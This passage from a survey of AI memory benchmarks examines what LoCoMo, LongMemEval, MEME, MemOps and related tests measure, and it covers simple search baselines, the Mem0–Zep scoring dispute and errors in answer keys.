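The agents that wrote the dialogue come closer to having aims, because they played Caroline and Melanie through months of plans and setbacks. But their timelines set out those events in advance. If the agent playing Caroline brings up adoption again in a later session, it may just be following its timeline, and the benchmark doesn't score its behaviour. The dialogue generation task does put the tested model in a speaker's place, but the model only continues a conversation whose direction the original agents had already set.

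*Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends the benchmark beyond explicit factual recall by testing whether a system's replies take into account earlier remarks that should constrain them. The original questions can test what a system knows about Caroline's plans, but they give it no reason to act on them.

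## LongMemEval and later tests of updating, forgetting and abstention

LongMemEval is a set of 500 questions about simulated chats between a user and an AI assistant. Like LoCoMo, it tests whether a system can answer questions about past conversations, but here the system is supposed to be helping the user whose history it is asked about. Since its release in 2024, other groups have written tests for abilities it barely covers or omits, such as forgetting on request and working out what else changes when one fact changes.

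### Hiding evidence in ordinary chats

Each LongMemEval item consists of dated sessions, a question, the question's date and the answer. The system receives the sessions one at a time and the question last, so it has to select what to store before it receives the question.

Wu and colleagues started from 164 attributes of a person's life, such as commuting, pets and musical instruments. A language model wrote a paragraph about an imaginary user for each attribute, and models then proposed questions. The researchers kept about 5% of roughly 1,000 candidates per question type and rewrote most of those. They broke each answer into evidence statements and had a language model play both sides of a chat around each statement. The model playing the user had to reveal the fact indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing that it had bought a car. People edited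 about 70% of these chats.

Wu and colleagues then mix the evidence chats into a much larger set of unrelated ones, following the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a short statement in a long document and asks a model to find it. Half of the added sessions are simulated chats about other attributes, and the rest come from two public collections of conversations with AI assistants. The shorter version of the benchmark has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and the longer version has 500 sessions. A question can require evidence from as many as six sessions.

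The added sessions make a history longer without making it much more confusing. The researchers avoided sessions that conflict with the evidence, so the user's commute may come up in only one or two of 50 chats. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) criticise histories assembled from separate short sessions because the abrupt topic changes make the pieces easy to tell apart.

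### Five abilities and their shortcuts

Wu and colleagues illustrate each ability with an item.

| Ability | What the user says in the history | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | They listen to audiobooks on a commute of 45 minutes each way | How long is my commute to work? | 45 minutes each way |
| Multi-session reasoning | They mention a piano, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set | How many musical instruments do I currently own? | 4 |
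| Temporal reasoning | They visit a museum with a friend in January and make two later visits, one of them with their dad | How many months have passed since my last museum visit with a friend? | 5 |
| Knowledge updates | They recall a family trip to Hawaii, and later a more recent one to Paris | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? | Paris |
| Abstention | They talk about a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank | How many fish are there in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank |

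To answer the commute question, a system has to keep a detail mentioned in passing and find it again. A search for "commute" is enough if the system stores every message word for word, but a system that saves only selected facts must first identify the detail as one that might matter later, which is the hard part. Other extraction questions are about what the assistant said. In one, the user asks for the name of a romantic restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended, and the answer is Roscioli. The name came from the training data of the model that played the assistant, so another model might give the same answer without finding the chat.

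The instruments question requires the system to find all four remarks and count each instrument once. The drum set is easy to get wrong because the user is thinking of selling it but still owns it. Since the answer is one small number, errors can cancel out. A system that missed the drums and counted a guitar twice would also answer 4 and be marked correct.

For the museum question, the system has to take the date of the visit from the session, because the user only said "today". It must then ignore the two more recent visits and count from 22 January to the question date, 25 June. Because the grader accepts answers that are off by one, a system that wrongly chose the 11 March visit, about three and a half months before the question date, could round up to 4 and pass.

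A system can answer "Paris" by keeping both trips and preferring the later one. It can also answer correctly without noticing that anything changed, if its search returns only the Paris remark. In their error analysis, Wu and colleagues found that about 90% of correct answers followed a successful search, and that most of the rest were knowledge-update questions for which the search had found the new fact but missed the old one. They take the 90% as a sign that readers cannot use shortcuts. It does suggest that lucky guesses of the Roscioli kind are rare, but a correct answer based only on the new fact doesn't show that a system can update an old one.

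To test abstention, LongMemEval includes 30 ordinary questions altered to contain a false premise. The fish question is a good test because the history contains two real tanks. A search will return passages that look relevant, and the reader must notice that neither tank is the right one. However, as with LoCoMo's adversarial questions, a system that had lost every chat about fish would also pass. Always declining would earn only 6% on the whole benchmark, so the problem mainly affects the abstention score. With only 30 questions, one answer changes that score by over three percentage points, and the standard error on a score of 80% is about seven points.

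### Preferences the user does not mention

LongMemEval also has questions that test whether the assistant uses a fact the user has not asked about. In one chat, the user mentions a Sony camera and a Sony lens. Later they ask, "Can you suggest accessories that complement my photography setup?" According to the grader's description of a good response, the user would prefer Sony-compatible accessories. The grader should pass any response that recalls and uses the user's information correctly, even if it misses some points in the description.

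These items are closer to the Lisbon example than the rest of LongMemEval is, because the assistant has to infer that the brand of camera matters. But the phrase "my photography setup" indicates which memories are relevant, while nothing in the flight request does. LongMemEval also has no matching items in which a stored preference is irrelevant, so a system that worked the user's known tastes into every reply would lose no points.

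### Recall@k

Annotators marked where the evidence for each question is, so researchers can score a system's search separately from its answers. Recall@*k* is the recall of the first *k* results. If *E* is the set of evidence passages and *R*<sub>k</sub> is the set of the first *k* results, then

$$\mathrm{Recall@}k = \frac{|E \cap R_k|}{|E|}$$

and the reported figure is the average over all questions. Suppose a search for the user's instruments returns ten passages, including the ones about the piano and both guitars but not the one about the drums. Recall@10 is 3/4, which looks respectable, but the reader will probably answer 3 and be wrong. In their error analysis, Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule and counted a search as successful only if it found all the evidence.

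Retrieving more results can raise recall and cannot lower it, but it gives the answering model more text to process. On the longer version of LongMemEval, with each conversation round stored separately, retrieving ten results instead of five raised GPT-4o's accuracy by six percentage points but raised that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only from 56.6% to 57.2%.

A search can also be narrowed by date. Wu and colleagues had a model convert a question about "March and April" into a date range, then discarded passages outside it. With GPT-4o setting the range, recall on temporal questions improved by an average of 11.3% for rounds and 6.8% for sessions. Llama 3.1 8B often invented a range for questions that had none, so the search discarded relevant evidence.

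With the researchers' best memory design, three reader models answered 15% to 19% of all questions wrongly even though the search had found everything they needed. These cases made up 40% to 50% of the errors. Accuracy on LongMemEval therefore depends on both searching and reasoning, and an improvement in either can raise it.

### The scores from 2024

GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when Wu and colleagues gave it only the evidence sessions, and 60.6% when its prompt contained the full history of 115,000 tokens. Telling the model to take notes before answering raised the two scores to 92.4% and 64.0% but left the gap about as wide. Llama 3.1 70B fell further, from 74.4% to 33.4%. The history fit into both models' context windows, so they lost accuracy even though the evidence was in their prompts. These results explain why the benchmark looked hard when it came out, but they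 don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

The researchers also tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, in the first two weeks of August 2024. The memory features worked only on the products' websites, so annotators typed in each chat by hand and opened a new session to ask the question. They used 97 questions, with histories of only three to six sessions. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% correctly, and Coze with GPT-4o answered 33.0%. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it could read the complete history.

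Because the direct-reading test used the same model, most of the gap probably came from the memory features. ChatGPT usually saved the relevant fact but often changed it later while condensing its notes. Coze often failed to save it. The trial left out abstention, questions about the assistant's own words and temporal questions that depended on session dates. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT's memory works, so the 57.7% applies to an earlier version.

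### Conflicting statements

A LongMemEval history typically contains one change that matters to the question. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which includes a test with many conflicts, called FactConsolidation. The benchmark feeds long texts to an agent in chunks, tells it to memorise each chunk, and then asks many questions about the same text. In FactConsolidation, the text is a list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones. The instructions explain that newer facts have larger serial numbers and tell the agent to use the newest one.

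Suppose fact 12 names Anna as Ben's wife, fact 340 names Clara instead, and fact 95 says Clara died in Bergen. To answer "Where did Ben's wife die?", the agent has to choose fact 340 over fact 12 and then find fact 95. On questions that combine facts like this, GPT-5 mini scored 28% and every other system scored 7% or less. The questions are answerable, since the reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% when the list of facts was only 6,000 tokens long, but its score fell to 14% at 32,000 tokens.

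Hu and colleagues call the ability selective forgetting, while *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) calls it conflict resolution. The second name fits better, because an agent can keep every outdated fact and still get full marks by choosing the one with the larger number. The numbering also removes a difficulty of real conversation, where the runner does not number their remarks and might mention the October race date again by mistake after the race has moved. Many of the newer facts are also false in the real world, so a model that falls back on its general knowledge will fail even if its memory is sound.

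Tavakoli and colleagues' benchmark, BEAM, tests updates and contradictions separately. It has 100 conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens, each generated from a continuous storyline so that its topics carry on throughout. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. One ability is using the newest version of a fact. Another is contradiction resolution, in which the system has to notice that two widely separated statements are inconsistent and reconcile them. If the runner said in March that they had never run a race, and in May that their last marathon was in 2019, the second statement would contradict the first rather than update it, and a system that simply chose the later one would miss the conflict.

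*Fortunate Recall* (2026), which introduces its own memory system, gives evidence that systems with similar scores on updates can differ widely on contradictions. On 70 questions of each kind, its system and Mem0 correctly answered 33 and 34 update questions, respectively, but 29 and 5 contradiction questions.

BEAM's marking also allows partial credit, unlike LongMemEval's, which is yes or no. For most questions, an automatic grader gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point on a checklist. According to *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), the score for questions about the order of events multiplies an F1 for naming the right events by a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of events. If a system lists four events and swaps two neighbours, five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

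BEAM also tests whether a model follows an instruction given much earlier in the conversation. If the runner had asked in March for all distances in miles, a September training plan in kilometres would break that instruction, even though the runner didn't mention units in September. As in LongMemEval's preference items, the model should use an earlier statement when replying about something else. It still only replies to messages from the user, because the researchers add each test question to the end of the conversation as the user's next message.

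### Deletion and knock-on changes

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems can recognize when a change to one fact affects another. For example, if the runner's race moves to November, a hotel booking for October may be wrong too. The benchmark has 100 simulated histories of about 35,000 tokens each, with 694 questions in six categories. Its three new categories are Cascade, Absence and Deletion.

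In a Cascade question, the user has stated a rule, such as that they will switch to a certain drug if they develop high blood pressure. They later report the condition but never say that they now take the new drug, so the system has to apply the rule. In an Absence question, the user has said that one fact depends on another but has given no rule for the new value. If the runner had said only that the hotel depended on the race date, the system should answer, after the date changed, that the old booking is now uncertain. In a Deletion question, the user asks the system to remove a fact, and the system must stop reporting it.

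Jung and colleagues check these answers before and after the change, and give credit only if both are right. If the user deletes pottery from their hobbies, the system must name pottery before the deletion and stop naming it afterwards. A system that never stored the hobby gets no credit. This prevents a system from passing by having lost everything, as it can on LongMemEval's abstention questions.

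Six memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 17% on Deletion, 3% on Cascade and 1% on Absence. GPT-4.1 mini also scored 3% on Cascade with the whole history in its prompt, so the memory systems were not the only cause of the low scores. The wording of the prompt also mattered. The standard prompt asked only for a value, which does little to encourage the answer "uncertain". When Jung and colleagues used a prompt on 20 of the histories that told the model to find the rule, check whether anything it depended on had changed, and then answer, Mem0's scores rose from near zero to 12% on Cascade and 37% on Absence. They acknowledge that this prompt tells the model how to solve the task, but the result shows that the system sometimes failed to reason about facts it had already found.

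The best results came from a simple system that keeps all its notes in one text file. With Claude Opus 4.7 writing the notes, it scored 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence over 20 histories, at about 70 times the original cost. Opus noted which facts depended on which others. When a fact changed, it looked for the facts that depended on it and rewrote them immediately, before any question about them. The user hadn't asked for this, although the software does call the model to revise its notes as sessions arrive. A system that worked out the same answer only when asked would get the same MEME score.

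*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks such changes into smaller steps. Its 403 short conversations cover remembering, forgetting, updating, drawing a conclusion from several clues, and sequences of these operations. Some of the 2,006 questions ask which message changed a fact, or what the fact was before and after. The researchers ask every question both with the evidence directly before it and with the evidence scattered through about 61,000 tokens of unrelated chat.

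An automatic grader also checks for leakage, the researchers' term for wrongly reusing forgotten values. When the evidence came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B were almost equally accurate, at 91.6% and 91.4%, but their leakage rates were 23.0% and 9.5%. For a user who has asked an assistant to forget a password, that difference matters more than the accuracy score. But some of the leakage may come from the test's format. Hao and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat nearby evidence in detail, including values they should have left out.

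MemOps still judges memory by what the model writes and does not examine what was stored. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes how this can miss errors in the stored memory, because the language model may compensate for them and answer correctly. *VitaBench* (2026) moves further from question answering by scoring choices about how to store information by their later consequences. In more than half of its cases, the best choice over a horizon of 120 differed from the best choice over a horizon of 5.

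Some MemOps questions require the system to apply what it has stored, for instance by filling in a form, calculating a reimbursement or drafting a reminder. Drafting the reminder doesn't test prospective memory, because the user asks for the text and the system doesn't have to decide when to send it.

### A successor about agents at work

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LongMemEval, replaces conversations with records of AI agents using websites, including an online shop, a forum and an office software system. Each history contains either 100 records, totalling 25 million tokens, or about 500, totalling 115 million. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know about a workplace: where things are on a page, what an action leads to, how to carry out a procedure, which problems keep coming up, and which assumptions are false there. The false-assumption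 questions continue the abstention items of the first version.

Each memory system under test returns up to 200,000 tokens of material to a reader model, which answers the questions. The reader model is the same for every system, which makes it easier to attribute differences to memory. To check for guessing, the researchers also asked leading models the questions without any history, and the best scored 14.1%. Their own system, which stores the records as files and has a coding agent search them, scored 72.5% with the history.

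The questions about recurring problems are written as messages from an inexperienced worker who is stuck, with a screenshot attached. This is a realistic way to consult a colleague, but because the worker always asks for help, the questions don't test whether an agent can decide whether to speak up when it sees the worker about to make a familiar mistake.

### Memory as a means to a later task

The test-time learning tasks in MemoryAgentBench measure whether an agent can learn from earlier examples, rather than whether it can answer questions about them. The agent reads a long series of short texts, such as bank customers' queries, each with a numerical label, and then has to label a new text. GPT-4o mini scored 82% with the examples in its prompt, while Mem0, using the same model, scored 32%. A system built to extract facts about a user is likely to discard the examples needed for this task.

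Other benchmarks score what an agent does. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) describes LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench as largely asking a question, having the system retrieve information, and checking its answer. It tests whether an agent can work out from past conversations which details to put into a software command. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) checks the state of a simulated world after the agent has finished, and success on its hard tasks depends on whether the agent acted on the latest value. Under this kind of scoring, the runner's assistant would have to book a hotel for the November race weekend and would get no credit for just stating the correct date.

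*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends such tasks over several sessions. Each of its 701 tasks is a chain of subtasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in another, from a list that includes unsuitable ones. In the travel tasks, the agent plans a trip for one person, and five to eight others then join. One may want to have dinner with a fellow traveller on the second day, and another may want a hotel rated at least two levels above that traveller's. The remaining tasks are web searches that add a new condition at each step and derivations from research papers in mathematics and physics.

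MemoryArena reports that agents with nearly perfect scores on tests such as LoCoMo do poorly on its tasks. A high score for answering questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use its memory in later work. But an agent can also fail a MemoryArena task for reasons other than memory. It could remember the television but misread the size of the stand, or be unable to do the physics. To find out whether memory caused a failure, researchers would need to run the same subtask with the earlier results supplied.

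MemoryArena gives an agent a goal that spans several sessions, which questions about a finished history cannot do. The agent chose the television itself, and its later purchases have to suit that choice. However, each session starts with an instruction for the next step, so the agent never has to decide to return to the shopping. In the race example, the user would similarly write in August to ask for a hotel near the start line, and the agent would have to remember the new date.

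## What simple baselines reveal about the scores

One way to check what a benchmark score means is to test a system that lacks the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it scores as well as a system with the ability, the score is not evidence of the ability. On deep memory retrieval, for example, a model with the whole conversation in its prompt did as well as MemGPT, so a high score there doesn't show that a system can manage its own memory. This result only shows that the test doesn't require the ability, which may still matter elsewhere. The comparison is also only useful if the baseline is well built, since almost any system can look good against a careless one.

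### Plain search over the raw history

Most memory systems use a language model to extract facts, write summaries, link related items in a graph or delete what is out of date. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, published in October 2026, tests a system called RAW-RAG that does none of this. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for giving a model passages found by a search.)

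RAW-RAG cuts the dated history into windows of 256 tokens, each overlapping the next by 32, and computes an embedding for each window. When a question arrives, it finds the 128 windows whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A second model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each window and scores the window's relevance. The reader receives the 15 highest-scoring windows and has to work out dates and changes from them. If the runner asked when the race was, the reader would probably receive both the March and the June remarks and have to determine that the later one replaces the earlier.

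The researchers compared RAW-RAG with up to 12 memory systems on four benchmarks, using one or two reader models for each.

| Benchmark and reader | Full-context baseline | Best memory system | RAW-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.30% | 88.12% (MemMachine) | 89.07% |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 80.60% | 93.05% (EverMemOS) | 93.70% |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 65.60% | 87.40% (Memora) | 87.53% |
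| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 29.31% | 37.06% (MemMachine) | 39.30% |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.17% | 44.71% (MemMachine) | 43.19% |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | not available | 43.84% (Memora) | 48.32% |
| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | not available | 47.88% (Memora) | 53.41% |

RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of the seven settings. Its lead on LongMemEval is less than one question in 500, and its leads on LoCoMo are under one percentage point, so these results are best read as ties. Even a tie supports the argument, because RAW-RAG has no memory management. Some of the competitors' scores come from their own papers, although the researchers matched the test conditions. RAW-RAG gave its reader a lot of text on LongMemEval, about 11,400 tokens per question, but its score rose to 89.20% when the researchers capped this at 5,000.

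Earlier papers had reported much lower scores for plain search. Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, got at most 60.97% from it on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini. That version returned only the two best chunks of 256 tokens, from conversations averaging 26,000 tokens. They stopped at two because three of their largest chunks, at 8,192 tokens each, would have covered most of a conversation, but that reason doesn't apply to their smaller chunks. The paper on Nemori, another memory system, reported 30.20% for plain search with the same model. Scores for plain search on LoCoMo therefore range from 30% to 89%, and a memory system's apparent advantage depends heavily on which version it is compared with.

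In *Memanto*, Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a simple search system at a time. They work for Moorcheh AI, which makes the search engine they used. Returning up to 40 passages instead of 10, with a looser similarity threshold, raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 56.6% to 77.0%. Later, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Gemini 3 as the reader added 4.8 points. The biggest improvement came from changing how much the search returned, which has little to do with how a system organises its memories.

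The best number of passages to retrieve varies with the reader model and the task. On MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini, RAW-RAG scored about the same with 5 passages as with 60, but about 12 points lower with one passage and about 15 points lower with 120.

Adding memory management to RAW-RAG lowered its MemoryAgentBench score. Replacing the raw windows with extracted facts cut the score from 48.32% to 28.70%, and adding summaries or a graph cut it to about 42.5%. Better designs might lower the score less, but these additions were also slow. RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to store ten MEME histories, while EverMemOS took well over two hours.

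PersonaMem-v2 is a multiple-choice test of whether a response suits the user in situations such as writing an email or translating a text. RAW-RAG did less well on it, scoring 49.62%, behind MemOS at 50.72% and EverMemOS at 53.25%, which both keep a profile of the user. RAW-RAG used the request itself as its search query, and a request for a translation may contain no clue to the preference that should shape the translation. *Locomo-Plus* tests this weakness more directly.

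### Switching off Mem0's updates

To keep its stored memories current, Mem0 looks up ten similar memories whenever it extracts a new fact, and a language model then decides whether to add the fact, update an old memory, delete one or do nothing. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* found that updates and deletions made up 4.39% of Mem0's 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo and 2.46% of its 428,858 decisions on LongMemEval. Many of the proposed updates were duplicates or malformed, and only 1.90% of decisions on LoCoMo and 1.34% on LongMemEval changed or removed any stored text.

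The researchers then ran Mem0 on LoCoMo with every update turned into an addition and every deletion ignored. Accuracy rose from 67.36% to 69.42%, about 32 more correct answers out of 1,540, and did not fall in any of the four question categories. If updates had been important to the score, accuracy should have dropped, though one experiment with one system doesn't show that updating is harmful.

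LoCoMo is poorly suited to detecting such a drop because it has no questions designed to test changing facts. LongMemEval does include knowledge-update questions. In a matched comparison, RAW-RAG, which never revises anything, answered 92.31% of them correctly, while Mem0 answered 66.67%. In another comparison, Memora scored 97.40% and RAW-RAG 91.03%, a difference of about five questions.

So a high knowledge-update score is no evidence that a system revises its store. For the runner's question, keeping both race dates works as well as replacing the old one. The two methods differ when a user asks the system to forget something, such as a password or diagnosis, because a raw history still contains it. On MEME's deletion questions, which are graded only on the answers, RAW-RAG scored 26% with GPT-4o-mini and 29% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best memory systems scored 37% and 48%.

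### Full-context scores and the Mem0–Zep dispute

In Mem0's own paper, Chhikara and colleagues found that a full-context baseline, in which GPT-4o-mini read the whole conversation, scored 72.90% on LoCoMo, compared with 66.88% for Mem0 and 68.44% for a version of Mem0 that stores memories in a graph. They argue that Mem0 is more practical. It gave the model about 1,800 tokens per question instead of 26,000, and 95% of its answers took less than 1.44 seconds, compared with 17.12 seconds for the baseline. Lower token use and faster answers are good reasons to use a memory system, but they don't show that it remembers more than a model that rereads everything.

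The paper also gave Zep, a competing product, a score of 65.99%, which started a public dispute. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep says that Mem0's researchers set up its software incorrectly. They gave both speakers the user role, which Zep thinks made its software treat them as one person, and put dates in the message text instead of the field meant for them. According to Atlan, Zep first claimed 84% for a correct setup. *26% accuracy boost*, a blog post on the dispute, reports that Mem0's co-founder Deshraj Yadav recalculated this as 58.44%, objecting to Zep's inclusion of the adversarial questions. Zep has since acknowledged a calculation error and gives its score as 75.14%.

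Both companies sell memory systems, so neither is a neutral judge of the other. Results from other developers don't settle the matter, and those developers also have products to promote. The table gives LoCoMo scores from five groups. The figures from the developers of Nemori and EverMemOS appear in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*. Memori Labs is another vendor.

| Who ran the test | Mem0 | Zep | Full-context baseline |
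|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (Chhikara and colleagues) | 66.88% | 65.99% | 72.90% |
| Zep | – | 75.14% | – |
| Nemori's developers | 61.30% | 58.50% | 72.30% |
| EverMemOS's developers | 61.00% | 81.06% | – |
| Memori Labs | 62.47% | 79.09% | 87.52% |

Zep's score ranges from 58.50% to 81.06% even among the three groups known to have used GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The four groups that tested both Mem0 and Zep split evenly on which scored higher. Penfield Labs notes that the benchmark has no standard procedure for running it. Each system stores the conversations in its own way and has its own answering prompt, and some use different models.

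Mem0's paper may also have mislabeled its category scores. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* points out that Mem0's four category scores, weighted by the number of questions in each, average 62.14%, not the published 66.88%. The average matches the published figure exactly if "open-domain" refers to the 841 single-hop questions, "single-hop" to the 282 multi-hop questions and "multi-hop" to the 96 open-domain questions. The same correction reproduces the paper's overall scores for Zep and for the graph version of Mem0. If the labels were mixed up this way, Zep's lead over Mem0 on "open-domain" questions in that paper was a lead on single-hop questions, which are simple lookups.

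Zep concludes more generally from Mem0's results that the benchmark does not test memory hard enough if giving the model all the text works better than a specialised memory system. The argument is strong, but it also applies to Zep's own results. Zep's corrected score is only two points above Mem0's full-context baseline, and Memori Labs found that the baseline scored eight points higher than Zep.

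A memory system can score higher than the full-context baseline, which Memori Labs calls a ceiling. When the RAW-RAG researchers asked for short answers to match the conditions of Nemori's test, RAW-RAG scored 85.78% and the full-context baseline scored 72.30%, both with GPT-4o-mini. A good search removes text that might confuse the model answering the question. The difference is larger on LongMemEval, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 65.60% with the full history and 87.53% with RAW-RAG.

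A stronger reader model may do well with the full history alone. Penfield Labs objects that the shorter version of LongMemEval does not separate memory from context window capacity, since a history of 115,000 tokens fits in many models' prompts. In the MEME results, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the full history than with RAW-RAG, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 20 points higher with the full history and beat every memory system. A ranking of memory methods based on one reader may therefore be wrong for another.

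### Vendors' scores in 2026

In a 2026 leaderboard, Mem0 lists its own LoCoMo score as 92.5% and Zep's claimed score as 94.7%. ByteRover has published two scores of its own, 92.2% and 96.1%. On LongMemEval, Mem0 reported 93.4% in April 2026 and compared this with 71.2% for Zep, but Zep's result used the older GPT-4o.

Simple search gets close to these scores even when an older model writes the answers. With a newer embedding model and reranker, and GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers, RAW-RAG scored 94.55% on LoCoMo and 89.93% on LongMemEval. A vendor's score in the low nineties on LoCoMo is therefore no evidence that its system does more than search. LoCoMo scores also have little room to rise, because some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong.

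BEAM is still difficult. Mem0 reports 64.1% on its one-million-token conversations and 48.6% on its ten-million-token ones. A model with a one-million-token context window cannot fit the longest conversations, so it needs some way to select from them.

### Storing, retrieving and reading

Good retrieval is not enough if the model cannot use the evidence. In RAW-RAG, three models received all the evidence for MEME's questions in chronological order, so nothing depended on retrieval. On simple recall, all three scored at least 97%. On cascade questions, where the model must apply a rule the user stated earlier, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.83%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 39.63% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 82.32%.

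With RAW-RAG as the search method, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost the same cascade scores, 4.27% and 3.66%. The evidence test shows that they failed for different reasons. DeepSeek could usually answer when it was given the evidence, so its failures came mainly from the search. GPT-4o-mini couldn't answer even with the evidence, so a better memory system would not have helped it.

*EvalMem* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis for each question. To test storing, it searches a system's memory for the necessary fact, using both the question and the known evidence. To test retrieving, it checks whether the system's own search gave that fact to the model that answers the question (the reader). To test reading, it gives the reader only the correct evidence and checks the answer. The table shows averages for seven memory systems, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Each figure counts the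 questions that a system got wrong and that had a fault at that stage, as a share of all questions.

| Benchmark | Storing | Retrieving | Reading | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 7.7% | 22.1% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| LongMemEval | 8.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% | 26.6% |

A wrong answer can involve faults at several stages, so the rows don't add up to the totals. On both benchmarks, about 69% of wrong answers involved a retrieval fault. A cruder diagnosis would have blamed storage more often. When the researchers searched the memories using only the question, they missed 29.8% of the facts that were there. Adding the known evidence and a more thorough search reduced the share they missed to 4.4%.

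The size of the reading problem depends on how researchers define it. In Wu and colleagues' tests of LongMemEval, 40% to 50% of errors followed a fully successful search. In *EvalMem*, only about 20% of the wrong answers on LongMemEval had a reading fault. The two groups tested different systems, but they also classified errors differently. *EvalMem* tests reading with clean evidence, and it records a retrieval fault if the evidence ranked below fifth in the results or made up less than a fifth of the retrieved text. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, overlooking a passage in sixth place would count as a reading error.

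Retrieval can also fail when everything it returns is relevant. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LongMemEval in which a user ordered a remote shutter release for a camera on 5 February and received it on 10 February. The question is how many days it took to arrive. An ordinary search found the order and several other chats about photography, but missed the arrival. The system replied about selling an old tripod.

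Li and colleagues' method first lists the facts that a question requires and picks passages that cover them. It then searches for new passages in up to three further rounds, with at most six searches in total. They compared it with other search methods, using the same stored text, reader and grader. Their method scored 82.2% on LongMemEval, compared with 72.4% for a search based on Mem0's. On temporal questions, it scored 84.2%, compared with 65.4%. Picking better passages from the first search scored only 70.4% on its own, so the improvement came from the further searches.

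A system can also lose the connections between facts when it extracts them. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* examined this using MEME's cascade questions and its questions about how a fact has changed. It checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer, and whether it also contained the rule or sequence of events needed to justify that answer. One system, MemU, retrieved the answer for 59% of these questions, but it also retrieved the justification in only about a tenth of those cases. RAW-RAG retrieved the justification in 62% of the cases where it found the answer. Without the justification, the reader model may receive the right value but no evidence that it is the current one.

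### Memory or reasoning

Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) object in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that LoCoMo and LongMemEval mix memory with reasoning. One LoCoMo question is "What might John's financial status be?" The reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", and the only evidence is John's remark that his children have so much while others don't. Another question asks whether Caroline would be likely to own Dr. Seuss books, based on her collection of children's classics. A system could store both conversations perfectly and still get these questions wrong, or it could get them right by guessing what such people are usually like. Petrov and colleagues want tests that require little or no reasoning, so that a wrong answer can be traced to a failure of memory.

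They also have a commercial interest, because their company, xmemory, sells a system that stores facts in predefined fields and does well on exact lookups. Their LoCoMo examples come from the open-domain category, which has only 96 of the 1,540 questions usually scored. But the objection also applies to many temporal and multi-session questions, because they require subtraction or counting.

The reply is that people also combine memory with reasoning when they use an assistant. The runner might want to know how many weeks of training are left, and an assistant that only recited the race date would be of limited use. Petrov and colleagues include such a task in their own evaluation. It describes a series of lunches and who paid for them, then asks questions, including how much people owe one another. Their system scored 95.2%, but it had to do arithmetic as well as remember the bills.

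Someone choosing an assistant can reasonably use the combined score, because they will depend on both its memory and its ability to answer from the evidence. To make a claim about memory alone, researchers need a second run that gives the same model the same questions along with the evidence. If the model still fails, its memory system is not the main problem. A third run with no history would show how many answers the model can guess, as it did for LongMemEval-V2.

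## Errors in answer keys and automatic graders

A score on LoCoMo or LongMemEval depends on the reference answers and the grader as well as the memory system. Some reference answers are wrong, and graders sometimes accept wrong answers or reject right ones. These errors matter most for ranking the top systems on LoCoMo, whose scores are less than a point apart.

### Wrong reference answers

In 2026, Penfield Labs checked the reference answers to the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that most papers use. It judged 99 of them (6.4%) wrong in ways that would affect scores. One answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the speaker only calls it "this beauty", and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The model's name appears only in the search terms for the stock photo, which memory systems never receive. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the reference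 answer gives the Sunday. Another 24 answers attribute a remark to the wrong speaker, so a system that correctly tracks who said what will contradict them.

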